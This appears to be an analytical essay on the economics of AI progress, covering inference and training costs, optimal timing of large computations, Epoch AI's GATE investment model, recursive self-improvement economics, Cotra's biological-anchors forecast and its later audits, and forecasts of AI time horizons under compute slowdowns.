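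Results on ARC-AGI-2 suggest that high costs can fall quickly. In late 2025, the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% with software that repeatedly checks and revises the model's answers. Chollet and colleagues report that this increased the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% without Poetiq's software, at $0.96 a puzzle. Tuning may have affected these results too, so costs may fall more slowly for work that developers have less reason to train on.

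For routine work, a high initial cost mostly delays the use of AI. If the first agent able to do a job costs 100 times as much as a person, and the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the agent becomes competitive after two to three years. At the 75-fold rate from ARC-AGI-1, it would take about one year. Falling prices help less when a buyer needs an answer to an open problem now, because that buyer has to pay what the best current model costs. Ord's argument is therefore stronger for research than for work that companies repeat.

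### Comparisons with wages

Even for ARC puzzles, it is hard to say when AI became cheaper than people, because estimates of the human cost vary widely. ARC Prize paid people about $5 a puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues assume one to two minutes of work at a median wage, or $0.30 to $0.60. At the same wage, ARC Prize's own average of 30 seconds would give about $0.15. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost of $0.52 is far below what ARC Prize paid, within Vahdati and colleagues' range, and more than three times the lowest estimate.

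Vahdati and colleagues concluded that AI costs 10 to 100 times as much as a person for comparable performance. Their own figures already made that doubtful, because Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.7% at $0.17 a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro is cheaper and more accurate than people, who solve 60% of the puzzles on average and take about 300 seconds on each, which would cost $1.50 at the same wage of about $18 an hour.

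The cost of one answer can be a small part of what an employer pays to automate a task. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated that, of the wages American firms pay for visual tasks that computer vision could do, only 23% are for tasks that would be cheaper to automate. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, much less than the cost of building and maintaining the system. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it covered systems that a firm has to adapt to each task. A general model that can already interpret photographs would avoid some of that expense, though the bakery would still need cameras and someone to deal with mistakes.

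The comparison is more favorable to AI in software work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at the research organization METR found that most successful runs by AI agents cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost. Counting only successful runs understates the cost of using agents, because failed runs also cost money. If an agent costs a tenth of the expert's wage per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs a fifth of the wage on average, plus the time someone spends checking which attempts failed.

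The more recent agents also cost little compared with a person's time. Opus cost $21.17 per 3D task in *Frontier3DBench*, which would pay for about 13 minutes of a person's work at $100 an hour. Sol cost $1.01, enough for 36 seconds. A developer could easily spend longer reviewing the result. For tasks like these, computation is probably no longer the main expense, and cheaper tokens would save little unless the agents also became reliable enough to need less checking.

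Chollet and colleagues argue that current reasoning models can reliably automate a task if their training covered the relevant knowledge and the task provides a clear signal of whether an answer is right. Someone has to pay to collect that knowledge and, if no automated check exists, to build one. These costs are fixed, so they matter most for problems with few customers. The researchers think many problems that AI could solve still cost more than society is willing to spend.

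## Economic models of how much to spend and when

A researcher who can afford a long computation today may still do better to wait. Next year's computer will usually be faster, and if the job is long enough, it can finish first despite starting later.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), worked out when this happens. They assumed that a researcher has a fixed budget, buys one computer and runs it until the job is done. If the job would take L years on today's machines, computing power doubles every T years, and the researcher waits w years before buying, then

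total time = w + L × 2^(−w/T)

At the start, each day of waiting shortens the run by L × ln 2 / T days. Waiting therefore pays only if L is greater than T/ln 2, which is 26 months when computing power doubles every 18 months. For longer jobs the best wait is

w = (T/ln 2) × ln(L × ln 2 / T)

After this wait, the run always takes T/ln 2. With a doubling time of two years, the best time to start a ten-year job is after about 3.6 years. The job then runs for 2.9 years and finishes about 6.5 years from now, 3.5 years sooner than if it had started immediately. A job ten times as large would finish after about 13 years instead of 100.

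The exact start date matters little. If the researcher with the ten-year job waits two years instead of 3.6, the total time, including the wait, is seven years. With a five-year wait, the total is about 6.8 years. The result depends much more on the assumption that computing power keeps doubling. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the calculation, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Prices can also rise temporarily, as H100 rental prices did in the winter of 2025–26.

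The formula also leaves out the value of partial results and of what researchers learn from an early attempt. Like Moore's law, it assumes that progress in chips doesn't depend on how many chips people buy.

### The longest training run

In 2022, Epoch AI used similar reasoning to estimate how long it makes sense to train a model. Suppose a developer wants to get as much computation as possible from a fixed budget by a certain deadline. An early start gives the chips longer to run, while a late start allows the developer to buy better ones. If computation per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length D yields computation in proportion to

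D × e^(−gD)

This is largest when D = 1/g, which equals T/ln 2. A developer who trains for longer than this will lose to a competitor who starts later.

Epoch AI's estimate of progress in chips, a g of 0.28, gave a limit of about 3.6 years. Including progress in algorithms, at a rate of 0.54, reduced the limit to 1.2 years. With more recent estimates, in which chips improve by 49% a year and algorithms threefold a year, the limit would be about eight months.

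Growing budgets shorten the limit further if the developer has to buy all the chips at the start. The limit would then be about six and a half months, based on Epoch AI's figures for all three trends. A developer who can add chips during the run, as money comes in, has no reason to delay the start for a bigger budget, so the limit goes back to 1.2 years.

A developer doesn't have to abandon an old run when better chips or methods become available. Developers regularly save partly trained models and can continue training them on new chips, sometimes with better methods. Continuing a run works less well when the new chips or methods suit a different design. OpenAI, for example, kept changing its system for the video game Dota 2 while training it. When the company trained the final design from scratch, it needed only 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the original. But OpenAI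 could not have begun with that design, because it learned what to change from the long first run.

The result also depends on the developer owning its chips. A developer who rents them can wait until close to the deadline and then use a very large number briefly, so 1/g is no longer the best training length. For companies that own their chips, the theory is fairly easy to test by recording how long they train their leading models. If they regularly spent two years on one run and still led the field, either the theory is wrong or progress has slowed. Training times don't show whether a model was worth what it cost.

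### How an ideal investor would spend

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates the budget instead of assuming it. It models a world economy in which a single planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

The planner can buy chips or pay for research into better chips and algorithms. A better algorithm gets more out of every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only with new purchases. Installed computing loses about 30% of its capacity a year, and expanding it quickly costs disproportionately more because factories and suppliers can't keep up.

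The planner then divides effective compute between training and inference. Larger training runs allow AI to do more kinds of work, and extra inference can substitute for some training. In one example, using up to 100 times as much inference has the same effect as making the training run ten times as large.

The model turns this combined compute, C, into the share of labor tasks that AI can do. The share stays at its initial value, f₀, until C reaches a threshold C₀, and it reaches 100% at C₁. Between the two,

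share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(C₁/C₀)

Suppose, with invented values, that AI can already do 10% of tasks, that it starts to automate more at 10²⁸ effective FLOP, and that it can do all of them at 10³⁶. At 10³² FLOP, halfway between those two levels on a logarithmic scale, AI can do 55% of tasks.

In the model, inference compute runs "digital workers" that do the automated tasks, and people do the rest. Because the tasks depend on one another, a shortage of human work limits total output even when digital workers are plentiful. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that this limit slows growth less than they had expected. With the model's default settings, the economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which automate more tasks.

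In this economy it makes sense to invest enormous sums before AI earns much. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation were worth that much, getting it a year earlier would also be worth about $50 trillion, and an investment of $25 trillion would pay for itself if it brought the date forward by more than six months. (This ignores risk and the lower value of money received later.)

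Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that introduced the GATE model, gives the optimal investment in AI for 2025 as nearly $20 trillion. The model's figure was in fact $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The article equates 10% of world output with about 50 times what the world was then investing in computing, so the 24% optimum was more than 100 times actual spending.

Epoch AI doesn't believe this number and advises against treating the model's outputs as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho call the default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They tried adding two assumptions that might explain why investors spend so much less. Assuming that a developer captures only part of the benefit of its research barely changed initial investment. When they also added uncertainty about whether AI could ever do more than 30% of tasks, optimal investment fell to about 15%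 of world output, still about 75 times actual spending.

The remaining gap probably comes from things the model leaves out. Many tasks need robots as well as software, and companies take time to adopt new technology. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes on unusually large profits. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, noted that a planner's choice matches a market's only under demanding conditions, and suggested adding taxes and subsidies to the model. He also criticized the model's fixed relationship between human and AI work, since AI might at first make experienced workers more valuable and later replace them.

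Potlogea and Ho still see the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they say one has to weigh this against AI's harms to others. It is hard to give the result much weight as investment advice, because nobody can check two of the model's assumptions in advance. The planner in the default version knows how much compute full automation requires, and Epoch AI assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task. An investor who doubts these assumptions has good reason to spend less. The model's predictions about growth are easier to test, because national accounts will show whether output accelerates as AI takes over more tasks.

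### Construction time and cautious investors

GATE makes rapid expansion expensive but sets no minimum time for building anything. Epoch AI argues in a separate article that building times will slow the growth of computing, because larger projects take longer to finish. It estimates the following lead times, from planning a project to using it.

| A developer's investment in computing | Main constraint | Lead time |
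|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Long lead times matter more because investors are rarely willing to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Nobody knows what it would earn. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Expanding in steps is safer. A company that spends $10 billion and then $100 billion before finding that returns have disappeared loses at most $110 billion, and avoids spending a further $1 trillion.

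Waiting for each expansion to show a return before starting the next is safer but slower. If three expansions take one, two and three years to build, they need six years in sequence but only three if work on all of them can start together.

Epoch AI put OpenAI's stock of computing at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, or about 2035 allowing for longer lead times. The later date is sensitive to how quickly lead times grow. Epoch AI first assumes they grow by a year for every tenfold increase in computing, but later in the article refers to eight months and calls four months plausible.

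Companies and investors can shorten the delay or work around it. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, while a project of that size would normally take one to two years. A company can apply for permits before it has the money, and investors may find ways to predict returns before a product is finished. A developer can also give training a larger share of its existing chips, which Epoch AI thought could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

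Construction times are recorded, so that part of the argument is easy to check. It is harder to tell whether investors wait for returns between steps. If companies start their next data center before the last one has earned anything, that would be evidence that investors don't wait, and the companies would be taking the risk that the argument assumes they avoid.

### AI that does AI research

Algorithmic efficiency could grow faster if AI does more of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists ask when this progress would become a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that it keeps speeding up even without additional human researchers or computing power. Automating research isn't enough for this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

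Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort. The paper sets it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models and tests on a common scale developed by Ho and colleagues. The third quantity is about 6.5 on this scale, so research effort has to rise by about 1/6.5, or 15%, for every point that an AI model gains on the index.

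The actual increase seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

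The comparison between 9% and 15% depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate suggests, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and AI may already have passed it. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 42%. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

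### Whether labor can replace experiments

Research effort may also respond less to gains in capability as AI improves. AI can add a great deal of research labor, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The economists cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

A standard formula shows what is at stake. Let L be research labor and E experimental compute, both equal to 1 at the start:

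research effort = (½Lʳ + ½Eʳ)^(1/r)

The *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − r), measures how easily labor and experimental compute can replace each other. In the next table, experimental compute stays fixed and only labor increases.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 2× labor | With 10× labor | With 1,000× labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1.5× | 5.5× | 500× |
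| 1 | 1.4× | 3.2× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1× | 1× | 1× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labor can at most double research effort without more chips. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labor and computing, but the later paper calls their findings inconclusive.

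The best test would be for AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, but this would be expensive. The economists suggest a cheaper alternative, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish the first three cases in the table, where doubling labor multiplies effort by 1.5, 1.4 or 1.3. These small differences matter because effort in the three cases differs by a factor of 250 when labor grows a thousandfold.

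More computing power may be necessary for other reasons too. If new algorithms mainly help at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms will eventually do little without larger training runs. AI may also improve only some parts of training. If the parts it can't improve make up half the cost, progress on the rest can at most double overall efficiency.

But the supply of computing power can grow. Better models can bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips, and this loop could keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not. The loop is slower than improving algorithms because it requires building data centers. For now, the economists note, outside investors finance most of the AI companies' spending, so the loop depends heavily on what investors expect.

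### A model with an elasticity of one half

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines growing compute with feedback from AI research in order to study agreements to pause AI development. The model follows a capability index F from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field:

yearly or monthly gain in F = φ(F) × (research compute)^½

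The exponent is the *research elasticity*. If it is one half, a developer needs four times the compute to double the pace of research. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, so its contribution to the pace doubles every year. The term φ(F) represents AI's contribution to research, and it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1.

Gan takes the transition's length, 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The index covers its second half in only the last three months. If compute stayed at its starting level, the equation implies that the transition would take about 32 months. If compute grew but AI gave no extra help, it would take about 30 months. Without either compute growth or extra help from AI, it would take almost seven years.

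The length of the transition also depends on the elasticity. With the same starting pace but an elasticity of 1, it would take about 13 months. Gan chose the value of one half and did not estimate it from data. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), uses the same value, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it. The model also assumes that better AI speeds up research even when compute is fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues leave open.

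*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), another companion paper, assigns 50% of a developer's compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In these models, moving chips from customers to research speeds up progress but reduces the sales that fund it. With an elasticity of one half, raising the research share from 50% to 60% would speed up research by less than 10%.

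### Measuring what AI researchers contribute

Direct measurements of AI's research output could eventually replace some of these assumptions. METR has tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $2,500, to gain each further 1% of speed, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. It considers this estimate very uncertain.

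METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimized version of the program and budgets of up to $10,000. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would buy a speedup of about 4%. The models made only small contributions.

People had already made many of the easy improvements before METR's agents started, which may partly explain this. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and has so far mostly picked the low-hanging ones. The same agent could look very productive on a neglected program and nearly useless on this one, so a single test can't show how much AI would speed up research as a whole.

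## Forecasts that turn affordability into dates

The planner in GATE knows in advance how much computation full automation requires, but real forecasters have to estimate it. In her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate it by comparing AI with the brain. She then forecast when a developer could afford that much computation, with a median of about 2050.

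Cotra defines transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast interview with Filan (2021), she says she uses the year when someone could afford to train a single model with that effect as a proxy for the year transformative AI arrives. It could arrive sooner if several cheaper, specialized models together had the same effect, or later if developers had the computing power but lacked the data.

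### Estimating the requirement

Moravec estimated the cost of a machine as powerful as a brain. Cotra also counted the cost of finding a program to run on it, which she thinks earlier forecasts of this kind underestimated.

Cotra began with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain's connections fire about once a second, and Carlsmith counted each firing as 1 to 10 FLOP. Cotra guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much. It could be somewhat less capable than a person, which lowers the figure, but engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, which raises it by more.

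The cost of training such a model is then

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Larger models need more examples, and the trend in language models suggested that a model of this size would need about 10¹³. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 10¹³ gives 10²⁹ FLOP if each example lasts one second, and proportionally more if examples last longer. Cotra's full probability distributions center closer to 10³⁰ FLOP.

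Cotra calls the length of an example the *effective horizon*, meaning how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a program that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first. Cotra didn't know how long the horizon would have to be for a transformative model, so she considered three ranges: up to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 to a million seconds (about 12 days), and a million to a billion seconds (about 32 years). The middle of the second range, on a logarithmic scale, is about nine hours, which gives roughly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

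She also used three other comparisons, or *anchors*. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, adjusted sharply upward because existing AI models learn much less efficiently than children do. The evolution anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. She estimated this by assuming that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, with brains like those of tiny worms. For the genome anchor, she assumed a model that uses about as much computation per second as a brain but has only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

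### From FLOP to a date

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's yearly output. After that, it could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year.

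The median requirements in the next table come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report. The last column is a simplified calculation from Cotra's inputs. It starts with 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 and halves all the requirements every 2.5 years.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 20% | 2039 |
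| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2041 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2047 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% | 2057 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2070s |
| More than any of these | | 10% | |

(Epoch AI's guide gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, which seems to reverse Cotra's weights.)

The three anchors with the lowest training costs together have 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%, so the median falls near the medium-horizon date. Cotra's full model gives each anchor a wide range and lets the trends level off gradually. It gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

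In the simplified calculation, spending reaches its cap around 2042, at about $400 billion. Before then, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by about two and a half years. After that, the delay is almost four years, because budgets have nearly stopped growing.

The 1% cap is higher than peak spending on the past projects it was modeled on. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts that peak at about 0.4% of American output a year for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for NASA during the Apollo program. Cotra thought transformative AI would be worth more than either, so she allowed 1% a year for five years and assumed the final training run would take a fifth of the total. She did not calculate how much a buyer could expect to earn, and a buyer who expected large enough profits might be willing to exceed the cap.

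Expected profit did affect the weights Cotra gave the anchors. She told Filan that if a transformative model could have been trained for $1 million in 2020, someone would very probably have done it already, so she gave less weight to the cheapest possibilities. She was less confident that someone would already have paid $30 billion. This inference assumes that companies would have known the model was worth training. OpenAI and its competitors had trained only a few very large models by then, and nobody could yet judge the method's value, so the fact that nobody had trained a transformative model may be weak evidence that it couldn't be done cheaply.

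### The tournament's inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 superforecasters answered questions that resemble the inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their median answers into that model.

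| Input or result | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for the requirement to halve | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that training is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

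Hadshar's comparison lists Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years, but also gives two years for 2025 to 2040, the figure in Cotra's original model. Hadshar inferred the superforecasters' doubling time of 8.4 years from their answers for 2024 and 2050.

Spending caused more of the 40-year difference than any other input. Cotra started from what a large company could raise. She thought a company with $50–100 billion in cash and a market value near $1 trillion could borrow enough to spend $100 billion on a final training run by 2040, if it expected to get a transformative model. Many of the superforecasters instead multiplied the current cost by a modest amount.

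The superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithms, but this moved their date forward less than it otherwise would have, because Cotra's model caps the total gain. For the medium-horizon anchor, the cap is a factor of 1,000, which is reached by about 2040 if the computation needed halves every 1.6 years. After that, further progress comes only from falling prices and growing budgets, and with the superforecasters' inputs, affordable computation takes about nine years to grow tenfold.

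Their spending forecast soon proved too low. If the cost of a run was $35 million in 2024 and doubled every 8.4 years, it would reach about $300 million in 2050, less than the $500 million that the *International AI Safety Report* gives for the largest runs in early 2026. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was much closer, but too high, probably by a factor of two or more. She had also overestimated the price of computation. In 2022 she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 almost tenfold, partly because newer chips were better and large companies paid less for them, and moved her median date to 2040.

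The superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted the model's 2090 date either. In a survey after the tournament, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%. So most of their skepticism must come from doubts about the model itself or its estimate of the computation required, which the tournament didn't ask about.

### An audit of the inputs

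Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach in 2023 with a compute-centric model in which AI helps develop better AI. A system that can do only some research tasks already speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, so the final steps take less time. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

To explain why even 2043 had come to seem late, Alexander used a 2025 audit in which John Crox replaced the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer data and projections. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while the newer figure was 10.7-fold. Their estimates for spending and chip prices were fairly close, but they left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to become 1.3 times as efficient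 each year, compared with 3 times in the newer estimate. That error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mainly on OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened that halving time because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. If efficiency triples each year, the computing power needed halves in less than eight months. Alexander thinks progress was faster on language models because matching AlexNet was an easy task with fewer improvements left to find.

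GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The table gives the year when effective compute would reach the medium-horizon requirement if it grew from that level at various constant rates.

| Growth rate | Per year | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 | about 2.5× | 2049 |
| Cotra and Davidson's expectation, according to Alexander | 3.6× | 2041 |
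| Epoch AI's figures in Crox's audit | 10.7× | 2031 |

The first row suggests that Alexander is too generous about Cotra's spending forecast. She was roughly right about spending in 2025, but she expected the cost of the largest run to grow only 1.4-fold a year after that. Cottier and colleagues measured growth of 2.4-fold a year up to 2023.

Crox ran Davidson's model with the newer inputs and got a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alexander notes that this fits current opinion, but the agreement doesn't confirm the model, since current opinion may be wrong. The estimate of threefold efficiency gains is also disputed. With the 2.1-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, effective compute would grow about 7.6-fold a year and the last row of the table would move to 2033.

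Auditing the growth rates doesn't test the estimate of how much computing power is required. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that making this estimate was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo kept the rest of her method but replaced the anchors with his own, much lower estimate, which gave a median of around 2030 even without faster algorithmic progress.

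Recent models give this objection some support. The largest training runs use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, and six years of threefold efficiency gains would multiply that by about 700, giving roughly 7 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the median for even the short-horizon anchor, yet these models can already do software tasks that take people many hours. They may still be far from transformative, but long tasks have needed less computation than someone might have expected from the anchors.

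Alexander argues that the choice of anchor matters little because the high and low ones roughly cancel out, and the model gives almost the same date with only the hours-to-days anchor. But the median would still shift if all the anchors were too high. Faster growth makes such errors matter less, since at 10.7-fold a year, a requirement ten times too high shifts the date by only about one year. However, Cotra told Filan that her estimates of the requirement span about 22 orders of magnitude, which would take more than 20 years to cross even at that rate.

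Cotra's results also looked more certain than they should have. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that she used single values for important trends such as algorithmic efficiency. A range for each trend would have shown how much the date depended on it. Alexander says Cotra's sensitivity analysis gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now commonly forecast.

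### Predictions that spending would slow

In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology predicted that rising costs would soon end the rapid growth of training compute. They used a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, and assumed that compute would not get cheaper. At that rate, costs would rise more than elevenfold a year, and a run that cost $5 million in 2020, about what it cost to train GPT-3, would cost more than $10 trillion by 2026.

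They were right that the trend could not continue, and later data suggest it was already slowing when OpenAI published it. But training compute has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A calculation like theirs can show that a trend must eventually slow, but not how fast growth will be afterward.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what a slowdown would do to AI's abilities. They measured ability with METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks. They assumed that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

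Y = F(A × C)

Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ is how strongly progress responds to more experiments, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows in proportion to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth of efficiency settles at the rate where the top and bottom of this fraction rise equally fast:

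growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Let γ be the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ is constant because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

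They tested this with two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, and the slopes were similar across families. But the lines flattened somewhat at the top, and they had to estimate time horizons for most of the models from other benchmarks. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

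The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its computing expenses, as reported by the news outlet The Information. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. With that slowdown, an AI agent could complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 on the old trend. The delay is seven years for completing such tasks 80% of the time.

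The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone that the old trend puts in 2029 arrives one year late, and one it puts in 2034 arrives six years late. The delays grow if returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening at the top might suggest. In that version of the model, even one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

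The derivation leaves out research labor, so it rules out a self-sustaining acceleration through better software alone. Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI grew 1.6-fold a year. With labor included, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%, nearly as much as without it. But if AI agents made research labor grow tenfold a year, then by the same equation this would more than make up for the lost compute. The seven-year delay therefore depends heavily on whether AI labor can replace experiments, which Cunningham and colleagues could not determine.

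### METR's readings in 2026

Whitfill and colleagues used a trend in which time horizons doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Several later estimates of the doubling time by other organizations were closer to four months.

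This acceleration conflicts with the idea that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, because growth in training compute did not speed up in the same way. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, a tenfold increase in compute came with a time horizon about 5.5 times as long on the old trend, and about 20 times as long with a four-month doubling time. Alexander links the change to models that compute for longer before they answer, which became common in 2024. If that was a one-time gain, growth may return to its old relationship with compute. If it reflects a lasting improvement in methods, slower compute growth would cause shorter delays than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

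METR can't easily settle this with its current tests. In spring 2026, it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours. AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks around spring 2027 if the time horizon doubled every four months, or in early 2028 if it doubled every seven months. Both dates fall before most of the slowdown that OpenAI projected. The 80% milestone is further off, so a slowdown would have more time to delay it.

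### Revenue and deliberate pauses

Forecasters can also use revenue instead of computation. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, used revenue as an anchor in August 2026. In general, forecasters who do this estimate how much AI companies would earn if AI did a given share of the world's paid work, then extend the revenue trend to that amount. Suppose the companies together earn $100 billion a year and the target is $50 trillion, about what the world's workers are paid. Revenue would reach the target in just under six years if it tripled every year, or in about nine if it doubled.

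A revenue anchor measures fairly directly whether AI is practical, because customers pay only for work that is worth the price to them. It also avoids guessing how much computation a brain-like model requires. But revenue can understate ability, because competition may push prices far below the value of the work, and a company may be slow to use a system that could already do the job. Rapid revenue growth is also hard to extrapolate over a 500-fold increase, since early customers are probably those with the most to gain.

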